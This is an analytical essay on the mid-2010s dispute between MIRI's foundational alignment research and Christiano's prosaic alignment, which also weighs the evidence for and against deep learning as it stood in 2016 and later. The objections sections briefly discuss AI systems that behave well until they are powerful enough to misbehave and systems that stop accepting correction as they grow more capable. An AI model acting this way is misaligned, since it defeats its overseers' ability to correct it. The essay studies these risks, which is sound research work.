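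This argument depends more than the others on doubt about deep learning. If someone knew that AGI would be a neural network, a theory would have to help with neural networks, and its coverage of other designs would no longer matter. It might help by making developers less confused, so that they could predict and fix problems in systems they had not designed from the theory. Using it as a blueprint would be much harder, because gradient descent would already have determined how the system was put together.

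Suppose that foundational work has a 5 percent chance of being useful if deep learning leads to AGI, and a 40 percent chance if something else does. With a 10 percent credence in deep learning, the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 36.5 percent. With an 80 percent credence, it falls to 12 percent. If foundational work were equally useful for every design, its chance of being useful would not depend on this credence, so doubt about deep learning would give no reason to prefer it.

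Deep learning's record also affected generality in a way that had little to do with forecasting AGI. Among the intuitions on Christiano's side, Taylor listed the idea that the details of good reasoning might be as messy as biology, where a few large ideas such as evolution help but simple rules capture little. She took the success of deep learning as some evidence that learning is usually the best way for a machine to acquire good rules of reasoning. Someone who accepted this would have less hope of finding a simple core in any design, even if they doubted that existing networks would ever become AGI.

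A different argument, from infeasibility, is that people cannot align systems found by gradient descent in time, so the best hope is to build another kind of system. This argument does not depend on doubt about deep learning.

Great confidence in deep learning would weaken the case for putting foundational research first, though. If existing methods were almost certain to produce AGI within ten years, supporters of a new design would have to get there first or persuade everyone else to wait. Soares argued that some alignment work had to come early because some directions in AI research may lead to systems that are much easier to align than others. That advice is useful only while researchers can still choose a direction. He reportedly expected an aligned AGI, if there was one at all, to combine ordinary machine learning with parts that look quite different. The infeasibility argument therefore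 most strongly supports foundational research when deep learning is a serious danger but a better design still has time to replace it.

The remaining argument is that few other people would do the work. MIRI said it chose questions that few others were studying, unlike the formal verification of near-future AI systems, which already had significant funding. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2017 that a research portfolio should cover the range of reasonable assumptions, and that MIRI's controversial work was useful because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions.

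Neglect is a good reason for one more person to join a field, whatever the prospects of deep learning, but only if the work already has some value. Almost nobody was working on prosaic alignment in 2016 either, so the number of people in each field did little to favor foundational research. For neglect to count against prosaic alignment, MIRI's supporters had to predict that machine learning researchers would later take it up without encouragement, and would not do the same for foundational research. That was plausible, because prosaic alignment fits those researchers' skills and interests. But by Christiano's reasoning about timing, work on prosaic alignment might have mattered most in the years before they arrived.

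These arguments don't establish which foundational problems to study. Taylor admitted that nobody had clearly argued that topics such as decision theory were the right way to investigate good reasoning, and that the choice rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to defend explicitly. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives the practical reason that reliable agent design raised more questions people could already work on than the other parts of the problem did. Christiano doubted that these questions were part of the problem. He suggested that people may have no settled decision theory themselves, so an AI might not need one to help them with what they currently want.

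### The difficulty of proving that something cannot work

In his 2016 essay, Christiano addressed the possibility that prosaic AGI can't be aligned. He wrote that some researchers, especially at MIRI, believed alignment was probably impossible for such systems, and that people would be in deep trouble if they built AGI before they understood intelligence much better.

Christiano replied that nobody should be confident that prosaic alignment is impossible. A claim that a problem has no solution covers every approach anyone might try, including those nobody has thought of. He compared it to the claim that nobody can break into a certain computer system, which has often turned out to be wrong for the same reason. An informal argument can rule out the approaches its author has considered, but he thought no argument against prosaic alignment was nearly rigorous enough to rule out the rest.

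He added that if the problem was infeasible, people badly needed to know, because they could not then expect to catch up on alignment after building prosaic AGI and would have to coordinate to avoid catastrophe. He thought AI researchers would probably need strong evidence of infeasibility before they would move to another approach or talk seriously about coordination. So even someone who expected the research to fail had a reason to support it, because understanding why it failed could persuade people to do what MIRI wanted.

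This depends on failure being informative, and Christiano had a general reason to expect that. In Taylor's words, he thought almost all technical problems are either tractable or "intractable/impossible for a good reason". Her example was a program that learns to predict one quantity from another. Statisticians can guarantee good results if later cases come from the same source as the training examples, but not if they are noticeably different, because two models that make the same predictions on all the training examples may make completely different ones on the new cases. A researcher who learns this knows which assumption to change. Christiano wanted to work on alignment by switching between looking for a solution and looking for an obstruction of this kind.

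He also had a possible obstacle in mind. Suppose engineers build a model of how people judge translations, then search for the translation that the model rates highest. The search is useful, but perhaps nobody knows how to aim the same method at what people really want without losing its efficiency. He told the researcher Wei Dai that this obstacle could well be insurmountable, in which case his most ambitious goal was impossible. The admission makes his reply more credible because it shows that his method could produce evidence against his own position.

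The reply is strong against near-certainty, but weaker against the more practically important claim that people probably would not manage prosaic alignment before AGI arrived. That claim was enough to justify MIRI's work on a different kind of AI, so MIRI didn't need to show that prosaic alignment was impossible. The claim covers only the approaches people will find and complete in the available time. Someone can reasonably make such a forecast from the state of current proposals, as people do when they say that nobody will cure some disease within ten years. If a researcher gives prosaic alignment a 25 percent chance of working in time, the possibility of an unknown approach doesn't refute her, because her estimate already includes it.

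Taylor noticed that the same logical point could count against Christiano. His method had to work for whatever AI technique proved most effective, while supporters of principled AGI needed to find only one good design. She thought that if Christiano's approach was doomed, it was probably because finding one good system is far easier than converting arbitrary ones. She saw this as a reason to pursue other approaches in parallel, but not to abandon his, because she expected researchers to run into a clear obstruction along the way.

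### Yudkowsky's objections and Wei Dai's

In 2018, Yudkowsky criticized a specific proposal by Christiano called capability amplification. In this scheme, many copies of a weak but trustworthy reasoner divide a hard task among themselves and together do better than one could. Engineers then train a new system to match the group, make many copies of that system, and repeat. In the summary MIRI published, Yudkowsky objected that he could see no concrete setup, with all its details fixed consistently, in which the whole scheme worked. When he raised a problem, Christiano's answer dealt with it but seemed to make another difficulty worse.

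This argument isn't about every possible approach, so Christiano's point about impossibility does not rebut it. It also doesn't establish that prosaic alignment is infeasible. If the leading proposal has severe problems that its inventor cannot fix all at once, that is evidence that a solution is far away. This evidence is stronger the more alternatives people have tried, and few people had tried any by 2018.

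Yudkowsky gave more general reasons in a longer comment on Christiano's research. He granted that gradient descent, given enough computing power, might produce human-level thinking, as natural selection had. But he thought the result would mostly fit its users' training examples while having "weird squiggles", strange behavior on inputs that look ordinary, so it would not be what they had trained for. Image classifiers already had this problem, since a slight change to a picture could make them label it as something absurd. He thought a powerful system that searches for unusual plans would keep finding such inputs, and he did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles.

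Christiano answered that engineers would train the system on the inputs its own searches produced, and retrain it as those inputs changed. Ordinary errors would then be tolerable. The hard problem was an error so bad that nobody could recover from it, even if it happened in the laboratory. A system could avoid such errors by keeping a wide margin from anything irreversible, without matching human intentions exactly. Training might plausibly reach that target, but Christiano called this a hope. He still had to show that a system could keep such a margin without giving up much, and that training could distinguish a system that keeps one from a system that would fail disastrously in some rare case.

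Yudkowsky also doubted that people could train a system to keep accepting correction as it grew more intelligent. He compared this to training a mind to believe that 51 is a prime number. He thought a very intelligent mind with that one fixed error could exist, but almost everything else it learned would push it toward noticing that 51 is 3 × 17. Similarly, he expected nearly any detailed way of thinking to lead a system away from deferring to people whose aims differ from its own, and he thought training on examples labeled by people would be too weak to prevent this.

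Another of his objections to having people inspect the AI's reasoning step by step was that much intelligent thinking is not verbal. A Go player can explain a move but may not be able to explain the intuition they learned from hundreds of games. An overseer would have to judge steps such as "learn an intuition for Go". He thought anyone who could recognize which steps add up to a safe, intelligent system would already know how to build one. This argument returns to MIRI's original intuition that alignment requires understanding. It proves less than he wanted, because people can often recognize good work they could not have produced, though they do this least reliably when the work is unlike anything they know.

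These objections all concern what happens if gradient descent succeeds, so they don't support neglecting prosaic alignment on the grounds that deep learning might not lead to AGI. Current systems provide some evidence about the objections, though it remains disputed. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which was adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, most current language models are pretty well aligned.

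Wei Dai thought Christiano was unlikely to find the kind of obstruction he was looking for. Dai argued that efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among the minds people could in principle build, so there is probably no fundamental reason people cannot build one. But they may still fail for many messy reasons. An aligned AI has to be more complex than one with a simple goal, and its makers have to design and maintain the extra parts, protect them from attackers, and preserve the AI's alignment every time they improve it. Each task may be possible, but together they may take more time than anyone has. A proof that one approach fails would cover only a tiny part of the possible designs, so developers would assume that another approach could work.

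Christiano was more optimistic that the work would give a clear answer, whether positive or negative. For each line of AI research, such as the search for better network designs and training methods, he hoped to find a general recipe for turning its products into an aligned system with relatively little extra effort. If he could show that a line of research allowed no such recipe, he expected to convince people to treat it with care. Dai pointed out that two lines might each have a recipe while their combination had none. Christiano said he would then work on the combinations people were most likely to use, though he admitted the plan had little chance without new abstractions.

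Christiano seems to have taken messiness less seriously than Dai did. According to *AN 80 why AI risk might be solved without additional*, an issue of a newsletter on alignment research, he thought clean algorithmic problems were usually either solvable within ten years or provably impossible. If the clean versions of alignment proved impossible, he thought the real problem was probably messier, and that messy problems tend to be long lists of relatively easy tasks. Even so, a long list takes many people a long time, and finishing it produces no proof that could persuade the rest of the world. Dai's objection therefore removes much of the reassurance Christiano offered to people who expected prosaic alignment to fail. But it doesn't favor agent foundations, which would have its own long list to finish. Dai was more pessimistic than either side and wanted people to look for approaches that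 relied on neither.

### Daniel Dewey's assessment

Daniel Dewey led the work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given MIRI a grant in 2016. In 2017 he published his view of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the part of agent foundations concerned with reasoning and decision-making. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this research, in part by talking to MIRI. No detailed version persuaded them or seemed to capture MIRI's views, so he used a simple one. In that version, advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. If they lack a satisfying description of how an AI should reason, they will make many mistakes in designing it, and even a minor one could be catastrophic.

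Dewey agreed that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no description of what it was doing that gave them confidence in it. But he doubted that MIRI's research would provide such a description. He knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete set of axioms to find or fix a problem in a real AI system, although two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work. He also thought that approximating an ideal theory on a real computer might destroy the properties that made the theory desirable.

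Dewey gave some weight to the opinions of other researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student, as well as its own technical advisers, to review papers from MIRI's agenda. They mostly thought the research had little potential to reduce the risk, though some found parts of it novel and impressive. Dewey considered whether MIRI's unusual style had put them off. He knew this could happen, because he thought MIRI's decision theory was very good philosophy, but few philosophers supported it. However, the reviewers had understood the papers well enough that he did not think style explained their verdict.

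From these considerations, Dewey estimated a chance of about 20 percent that the research, if it matured and people did little other alignment work, would significantly help developers build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10 percent because he thought it would probably work better to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with people in unfamiliar situations. Drawing heavily on Christiano's writing, he argued that a rough idea of what people want would be enough for such a system to ask them questions and avoid manipulating them, which would give people the chance to correct it. He also expected that if a lack of theory did cause serious problems, some of them would appear in earlier and weaker systems. He made an exception for systems that behave well only until they are powerful enough to misbehave, the case that worried MIRI most.

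Soares replied that he was worried about choices that look minor early in a design and are very hard to undo, not that every small bug would be fatal. The C programming language, designed in the early 1970s, marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still had security holes decades later because of it. If a careful team failed, he thought the most likely outcomes were that its AI did not work, or that the team could see it was misaligned but could not fix it in a reasonable time. That weakens Dewey's reason for waiting, because an early warning does little good if fixing the problem takes many years of theoretical work.

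Dai questioned whether the comparison was fair, since Christiano's approach might look more promising only because far fewer people had examined it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticize, since he was already writing code, and that many of their problems would also appear in MIRI's approach once its researchers filled in the details. Dai also noted that the four technical advisers on the MIRI grant, who included Christiano and Dario Amodei, all had a background in machine learning or favored alignment methods based on it. Dewey had called his advisers' judgment probably the most important evidence for his view that few AI researchers supported the work, so his assessment was less independent of Christiano's side than it may appear.

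Dewey's estimate depended partly on the future of deep learning. He thought MIRI's research was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon and resembled existing systems, and much of his remaining confidence came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different. He was unsure whether he and MIRI disagreed about this. He suspected they might disagree more about whether any other kind of alignment research could succeed.

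He still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of MIRI's work, because a 10 percent chance was worth something, other researchers and funders were unlikely to take the work on, and MIRI could use the money immediately. But he expected it to bring fewer machine learning researchers into AI safety than other projects would. He judged that MIRI was already about the right size to keep pursuing the possibility, and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

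## How strong the doubts about deep learning were

Dewey's estimate depended partly on whether advanced AI would resemble the systems of his day, and in 2016 there were serious reasons to doubt that it would. The best reason to hold back from prosaic alignment was that AI researchers had changed their leading methods several times.

Early AI researchers mostly expected to write human skills down as rules and store human knowledge in databases. AI textbooks often did not mention learning until the mid-1980s, as François Chollet recalls in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Neural networks then became a leading approach to machine learning, lost that position in the 1990s, and regained it after 2012. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar change in speech recognition. Hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain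 of unseen states with probabilities attached, led that field from the late 1980s until neural networks replaced them piece by piece.

Someone could have used this record to argue against prosaic alignment. Each method that led the field eventually lost its lead, and AGI was probably decades away, so deep learning would probably lose its lead before anyone built AGI. Alignment work tied to it might then become useless. For example, a researcher who spent the early 1980s on ways to check a program's hand-written rules for dangerous contradictions would have had little to offer the designers of a neural network, which has no such rules. This argument is a reconstruction: critics of deep learning supplied most of the premises, but none of them seems to have applied them to alignment research.

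The history is less discouraging than it looks, because methods that fall out of favor can come back. Lake and colleagues point out that the deep learning of 2016 often used the same learning algorithms as the neural networks of the 1980s. Research done in 1986 on how such networks go wrong would have been unfashionable for fifteen years and then become very relevant.

### What the critics said networks could not do

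The technical doubts were more specific than the historical one. Lake and colleagues, who were cognitive scientists, wrote theirs in the spring of 2016, before Christiano's essay. One of their main examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind had trained a network on 49 Atari games, and it matched or beat a professional game tester on 29 of them. On Frostbite, it scored less than 10 percent of the professional's level after about 924 hours of play, although the professional had practiced for only about two hours.

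Later versions of the network reached 83 and 96 percent of the professional's score. They still learned slowly, and after two hours one of them played hardly better than random. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play, practiced for at most 20 minutes, and scored about as well as the professional or better. Lake and colleagues added that a person can immediately switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little, while the network would need substantial retraining.

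A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to a new game with years of other experience, while the network starts with nothing. The authors agreed and said this was their point. They wanted machines that also start with some knowledge, such as a basic grasp of physical objects and of other people's goals, but they allowed that future networks might learn it from related tasks instead of having it built in. Their evidence therefore counted against networks that start from scratch on each task, and much less against networks that have already learned a lot about other things.

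Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought the problem went deeper. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) listed ten failings, including the need for huge amounts of data, poor transfer to new situations, and no natural way to represent cause and effect or the nested structure of sentences. He thought many of them came from a single weakness, which he had shown in a small experiment in 1997. He trained networks, using only even numbers, to output whatever number they received as input. The numbers were in binary, so the input for 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. The networks handled new even numbers well but failed on every odd one, answering 14, for example, when given 15.

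The network failed because no even number uses the unit for 1, so in training the correct output for that unit was always "off", and the network never learned to switch it on. A person who saw the same examples would guess the rule. Adding more units or layers did not help. Marcus concluded that networks can fill in the gaps between their training examples but can't go beyond the region those examples cover.

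He argued that the much larger networks of 2017 failed in the same way. A program that had mastered the Atari game Breakout did badly when experimenters moved the paddle to a slightly different height. When researchers added a misleading sentence to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen systems fell from 75 to 36 percent.

Chollet, a Google researcher who had created a widely used deep learning library, reached a similar view. In the Keras Blog's *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), he explained that a network is a long chain of smooth geometric transformations, which gradient descent adjusts until they map inputs close to the right outputs. A network can learn a task if a smooth mapping exists and the examples cover it densely. He called this "local generalization". In his example, a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn to land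 a rocket on the moon, while people can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts.

Chollet also predicted that nobody could train a deep learning model to read a product description and produce the source code, even with a dataset of millions of descriptions paired with code that engineers had written to meet them. He thought that programming, scientific reasoning and long-term planning were out of reach for deep learning however much data it had, and that larger networks would ease the problem only superficially. Marcus thought much the same about common sense. As far as he knew, nobody had even tried to use deep learning to answer questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

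Some deep learning researchers shared these doubts. Marcus cited Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, who had said in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how gradient descent should change each number in a network. The news site Axios paraphrased Hinton as saying that researchers would probably have to invent entirely new methods.

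In his 2019 paper, Chollet argued that skill alone reveals little about a system's intelligence, because engineers can produce almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. People who play chess well must be good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess, but a chess program may play well because its designers built in what they had learned.

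If Chollet was right, even a long list of superhuman programs would be weak evidence that AGI was near. But his definition isn't the standard that matters for alignment. An AI that could do most intellectual work would be just as dangerous if it had needed a wasteful amount of data to learn each skill. Its inefficiency would matter only if nobody could get enough data for some important skills.

### The evidence that scale was working

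In 2016, AlphaGo was the most famous evidence against doubts about deep learning. Experts had long considered Go too subtle for brute calculation, so a network that learned to judge positions well seemed to have acquired something like intuition. But Chollet wrote in the Keras Blog's *The future of deep learning* that programmers had designed most of AlphaGo's intelligence, including the search through possible moves, and that learning happened only in specialized parts of the system.

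The amount of practice AlphaGo had also limits what its success showed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) estimated that the program had played perhaps a hundred million games against itself, 2,000 times as many as the roughly 50,000 its opponent Lee Sedol had played in his life. A Go program can easily get that much practice because the rules are fixed and a computer can play both sides. Nobody can run a hundred million trial versions of a merger or a clinical study. AlphaGo was good evidence that deep learning could reach the highest level of skill in tasks that allow almost unlimited practice, but much weaker evidence about the rest of intellectual work.

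Broader evidence came after Christiano's essay. According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program. Doubling every two years, the ordinary rate of improvement in computer chips, would have produced a sevenfold increase. This suggested that the advances of those years had used something companies could keep buying. Much of the growth had already happened by 2016, but nobody had yet published this measurement.

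The trend had weaknesses as evidence. It measured how much computing power developers used, not what they achieved with it. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* notes that OpenAI picked well-known results that had used a lot of computing power for their time, and that AI Impacts had not verified the calculations.

Carey (2018) objected within two months that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable. Doubling every 3.4 months multiplies computing power about 1,500 times in three years, so at constant prices, a $10 million training run in 2018 would have been followed by one costing about $15 billion in 2021. Developers did not keep up that pace. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the computing power in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021. Anyone who extended OpenAI's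 trend would have badly overestimated computing power in those years, but might still have been right that more of it would bring more ability.

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the most general argument for scale in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their systems, which helped for a while, but then a more general method that could use much more computing power outperformed those systems. He thought learning and search were the two kinds of method that could keep improving with more computing power.

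Sutton's essay partly answers the argument from history. If past changes of method tended to favor methods that use more computation, a forecaster in 2016 could expect the next change to do the same, and deep learning was an excellent candidate. But the winners in his examples included the search programs that beat people at chess and the hidden Markov models that once led speech recognition, neither of which is deep learning. Someone could accept his lesson and still expect a different general method to replace neural networks. Marcus's collection of doubts also includes some evidence from Chollet, who said in December 2017 that progress on most of the problems deep learning had transformed, such as vision and speech, had reached diminishing returns in the previous two years.

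### What researchers expected

Grace and colleagues ran the largest expert survey of the period in May and June 2016, a few months after AlphaGo's victory. They wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21 percent) replied. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a more demanding standard than AGI.

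Each person gave probabilities for several dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance within 9 years and a 50 percent chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. These numbers depended heavily on how the question was worded and who answered it. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, which is logically almost the same question, the 50 percent point moved to 122 years. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those from North America expected it in 74.

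The survey covered when such machines would arrive but not which methods would produce them. It included questions about how much inputs such as better hardware speed up research, but none about whether deep learning would be enough. A respondent who expected AGI in 2061 might have been imagining a very large neural network or a method nobody had thought of yet, so the results can't confirm or refute Christiano's estimate of more than 10 percent.

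In an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013, including people at a conference on AGI and the hundred most cited authors in AI, and got 170 responses. Respondents could choose several answers.

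| Approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine several mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large collections of data | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

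Neural networks were already a respectable choice in Müller and Bostrom's survey, although most of deep learning's successes were still to come. They were one choice among many, and almost a third of the responses included completely unknown methods. The figures are not probabilities, and someone who chose neural networks may have thought of them as a useful part of a machine that also needed several new ideas. Müller and Bostrom described the list of options as an eclectic mix of no great significance, and said they included it partly to get people thinking before asking them for dates.

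### What credence this evidence allowed

None of the critics put a number on the chance that deep learning would lead to AGI, and the failures of 2016 did little to show that the chance was very low. Those failures would not have been very surprising even if deep learning was going to succeed, because any technology that is decades from maturity lacks most of the abilities it will eventually have. A Frostbite player that learns 500 times too slowly is roughly what one would expect to see on the way to either success or a dead end.

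Suppose a researcher had a 30 percent credence that deep learning would eventually work, and thought failures like these were 70 percent likely if it would and 95 percent likely if it was a dead end. By Bayes' rule, her credence should fall to 24 percent (0.21 ÷ 0.875). For it to fall to 2 percent, the failures would have to be about 21 times as likely if deep learning was a dead end as if it would work, and the critics' examples were much weaker evidence than that.

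Marcus had a better reply to this than the others did. He claimed that the same failure had persisted from the tiny networks of 1997 to the large ones of 2017. If scale was going to fix it, there should have been some sign of improvement in those twenty years. This argument deserves more weight than a list of abilities that networks still lacked. But some of the problems did show signs of improvement. The Frostbite score rose from under a tenth of the professional's score to nearly equal to it in about a year, through changes to the training procedure that required no new theory of intelligence.

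The critics' own recommendations were also milder than a credence of 1 percent would suggest. Marcus, Lake and colleagues, and Chollet all expected neural networks to be part of the answer but doubted that they would be the whole answer. Marcus called deep learning one tool among many and wanted to combine it with symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit rules and variables, rather than abandon it. Lake and colleagues wanted to build on the success of neural networks and expected future ones to look very different. Chollet predicted a blend of neural networks and ordinary program code, trained in new ways.

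This makes the critics' disagreement with Christiano narrower than it first appears. Prosaic AGI excludes deep new insights, but not techniques other than neural networks. AlphaGo, for example, already combined learning with search. Marcus's combination of networks and symbols would arguably have produced prosaic AGI if it had needed only good engineering, but not if it had needed a discovery about how people represent abstract ideas. The critics mostly expected something closer to a discovery, but their examples don't show that one was necessary.

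The argument from history doesn't support a tiny credence in prosaic AGI either. If a leading method has an even chance of losing its place every 15 years, which is a pessimistic assumption, deep learning would have a 66 percent chance of still leading after 9 years and a 12.5 percent chance after 45. The combined forecast in Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence within 9 years and another 40 percent over the following 36. Together, these figures imply at least an 11.6 percent chance (0.10 × 0.66 + 0.40 × 0.125) that it arrives while deep learning still leads. If half of those cases also needed a deep new insight, the chance of prosaic AGI would be about 6 percent.

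The inputs are rough, but a skeptic would need to be confident that AGI was far away to get a much lower figure. At the same rate of turnover, someone who thought it was a century away would get about 1 percent. That estimate would depend on a firm view about timing, which few researchers shared in 2016, and not on any particular failing of neural networks.

High confidence in deep learning was no better supported. Its successes were in narrow tasks with plentiful data or practice, several of its most accomplished researchers expected to need new methods, and nobody had a convincing account of how a network would learn to plan or reason about unfamiliar situations. The evidence available in November 2016 did not justify putting the probability of prosaic AGI at 80 percent.

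The evidence at the time could reasonably support estimates from perhaps 5 to 50 percent for the chance that deep learning would succeed. Christiano's figure of more than 10 percent was within that range and fairly cautious. Later evidence could move people's estimates within the range or beyond it, and MIRI changed its view in 2017. The doubts of 2016 were good reasons to be unsure that deep learning would succeed, but they did not justify treating its success as a remote possibility.

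### The doubts in late 2026

Many of the specific predictions have failed. The clearest case is Chollet's claim that programming would stay out of reach however much data a model had. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote over 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026. This is the company's own count, and people still direct much of the work, but it is hard to reconcile with Chollet's claim. Language models also answer questions like the one about the polyester shirt, and can usually use an invented word correctly after reading one definition.

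The researchers surveyed in 2016 were also too cautious about some things. Their median estimate for a machine that routinely proves publishable theorems, and chooses which theorems to prove, was about 43 years, or roughly 2059. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026). The survey's milestone required work that top journals would publish, and mathematicians will need some time to judge whether these papers meet that standard.

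Chollet's 2019 paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test made up of small visual puzzles whose rules the solver has to infer from a few examples. He meant it to measure a system's ability to learn something new, which developers could not produce simply by giving the system more practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the test and its successors, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5 percent on the original version.

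The foundation's newest version, ARC-AGI-3, tests systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When it appeared in March 2026, the best leading model scored about half a percent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent with the standard software that connects every model to the test. It scored 99.9 percent with other software, which included OpenAI's own features for managing which information the model keeps in its context. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

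The difference between those scores revives Chollet's complaint about AlphaGo. If the same network does much better inside different software, some of the credit belongs to whoever designed the software. *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* records his view that language models cannot adapt to real novelty, at least until people run them inside a search loop or let them keep learning during the task. Developers have since made heavy use of search loops. But search and trial-and-error learning were both familiar in 2016, so a system that needs only these additions still looks prosaic in Christiano's sense, even if Chollet was right about the networks and the additions made the difference.

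Other doubts have held up better. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so Lake and colleagues' point that humans learn more efficiently still stands. Manning's *The future of AI*, a chapter in a recent deep learning textbook, has a section titled "Scale isn't all you need" and lists difficulty with novelty and sensitivity to phrasing among the weaknesses of current models. These may be permanent limits, or problems that developers can work around by spending more money.

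Prominent skeptics still have doubts. In September 2026, Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI, according to *AGI has arrived* in the Spanish newspaper Expansión. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported that month in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. LeCun objects to a particular way of using deep learning. He has long favored networks that learn to predict what happens in video. If one of those became an AGI, he would have been right about language models, but Christiano might still have won his broader bet on neural networks.

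Forecasters remain divided about timing. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median expert on its panel gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and that of a group of forecasters with strong records was 2047. The definition of AGI was demanding, because the AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Like the 2016 survey, these forecasts are about dates, and someone who expects AGI in 2050 may still think it needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

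## What research was done from 2014 to 2019, and for what reasons

Doubts about deep learning were reasonable in 2016, but people who held them may have chosen their research for other reasons. MIRI is the best case to examine. It launched a research program on AGI resembling machine learning systems, cut it back within about a year, and explained its plans to donors during that time.

### MIRI's money and people

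MIRI was so small that a few departures could change its direction. In the autumn of 2016, it employed seven technical researchers and seven contractors, two of whom were interns. It hoped to eventually reach 13 to 17 technical staff.

| Year | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.95 million | Budget |
| 2015 | $1.65 million | Budget |
| 2016 | $1.73 million | Spending (latest budget $1.75 million) |
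| 2017 | Just under $2.1 million | Spending (April plan $2.1–2.5 million) |
| 2018 | $2.8 million | Forecast from December 2017 |
| 2019 | $3.5 million | Forecast from December 2017 |

The final figure for 2017 comes from MIRI (2018), and the forecasts for 2018 and 2019 come from MIRI (2017), the organization's December 2017 appeal to donors. The forecast for 2019 was much too low, since MIRI later put its spending at $5.4 million or more in every year from 2019 to 2024.

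MIRI had planned to put half of its research effort into AAMLS. That would have meant three or four researchers and less than $0.9 million a year, even counting half of the rent and administration. An organization of MIRI's size can't easily run two ambitious programs, so a shortage of money might explain why it did little prosaic alignment at first.

Lack of money is a poor explanation for MIRI's choice of research from 2017 on. MIRI raised $5.85 million that year, more than two and a half times as much as the year before, with about 42 percent of it in cryptocurrency. It could have paid for a much larger machine learning program than the one it had planned, but it spent the money on other research.

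### What happened to the machine learning agenda

MIRI treated AAMLS as a kind of insurance. In the discussion of its 2016 fundraiser, someone at MIRI wrote that the agenda rested on a relatively pessimistic scenario, in which AGI might arrive soon and might use technology hardly more principled than the deep learning of the day. This person therefore saw the success of deep learning as one of the bad cases to prepare for, but was somewhat optimistic that people could still achieve a good outcome.

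MIRI's work on AAMLS, which it had pursued as insurance, did not last long. In March 2017, Nate Soares predicted how much public progress MIRI would make that year in each of its research areas, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI classified most AAMLS work under error tolerance (reducing the harm from a system's mistakes) or value specification (getting a system to pursue what people want). Soares predicted a 1 for both, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017).

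He had some reason for the low predictions. He had predicted a 3 for error tolerance in both 2015 and 2016, then rated each year's progress a 1. Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction, two topics from agent foundations, had received a 5 in both years. But his predictions combined how easy he expected progress to be with how many hours MIRI planned to invest, so a low number may partly reflect a plan to spend less time. MIRI had also launched AAMLS only in May 2016, so most of the earlier record predates the program.

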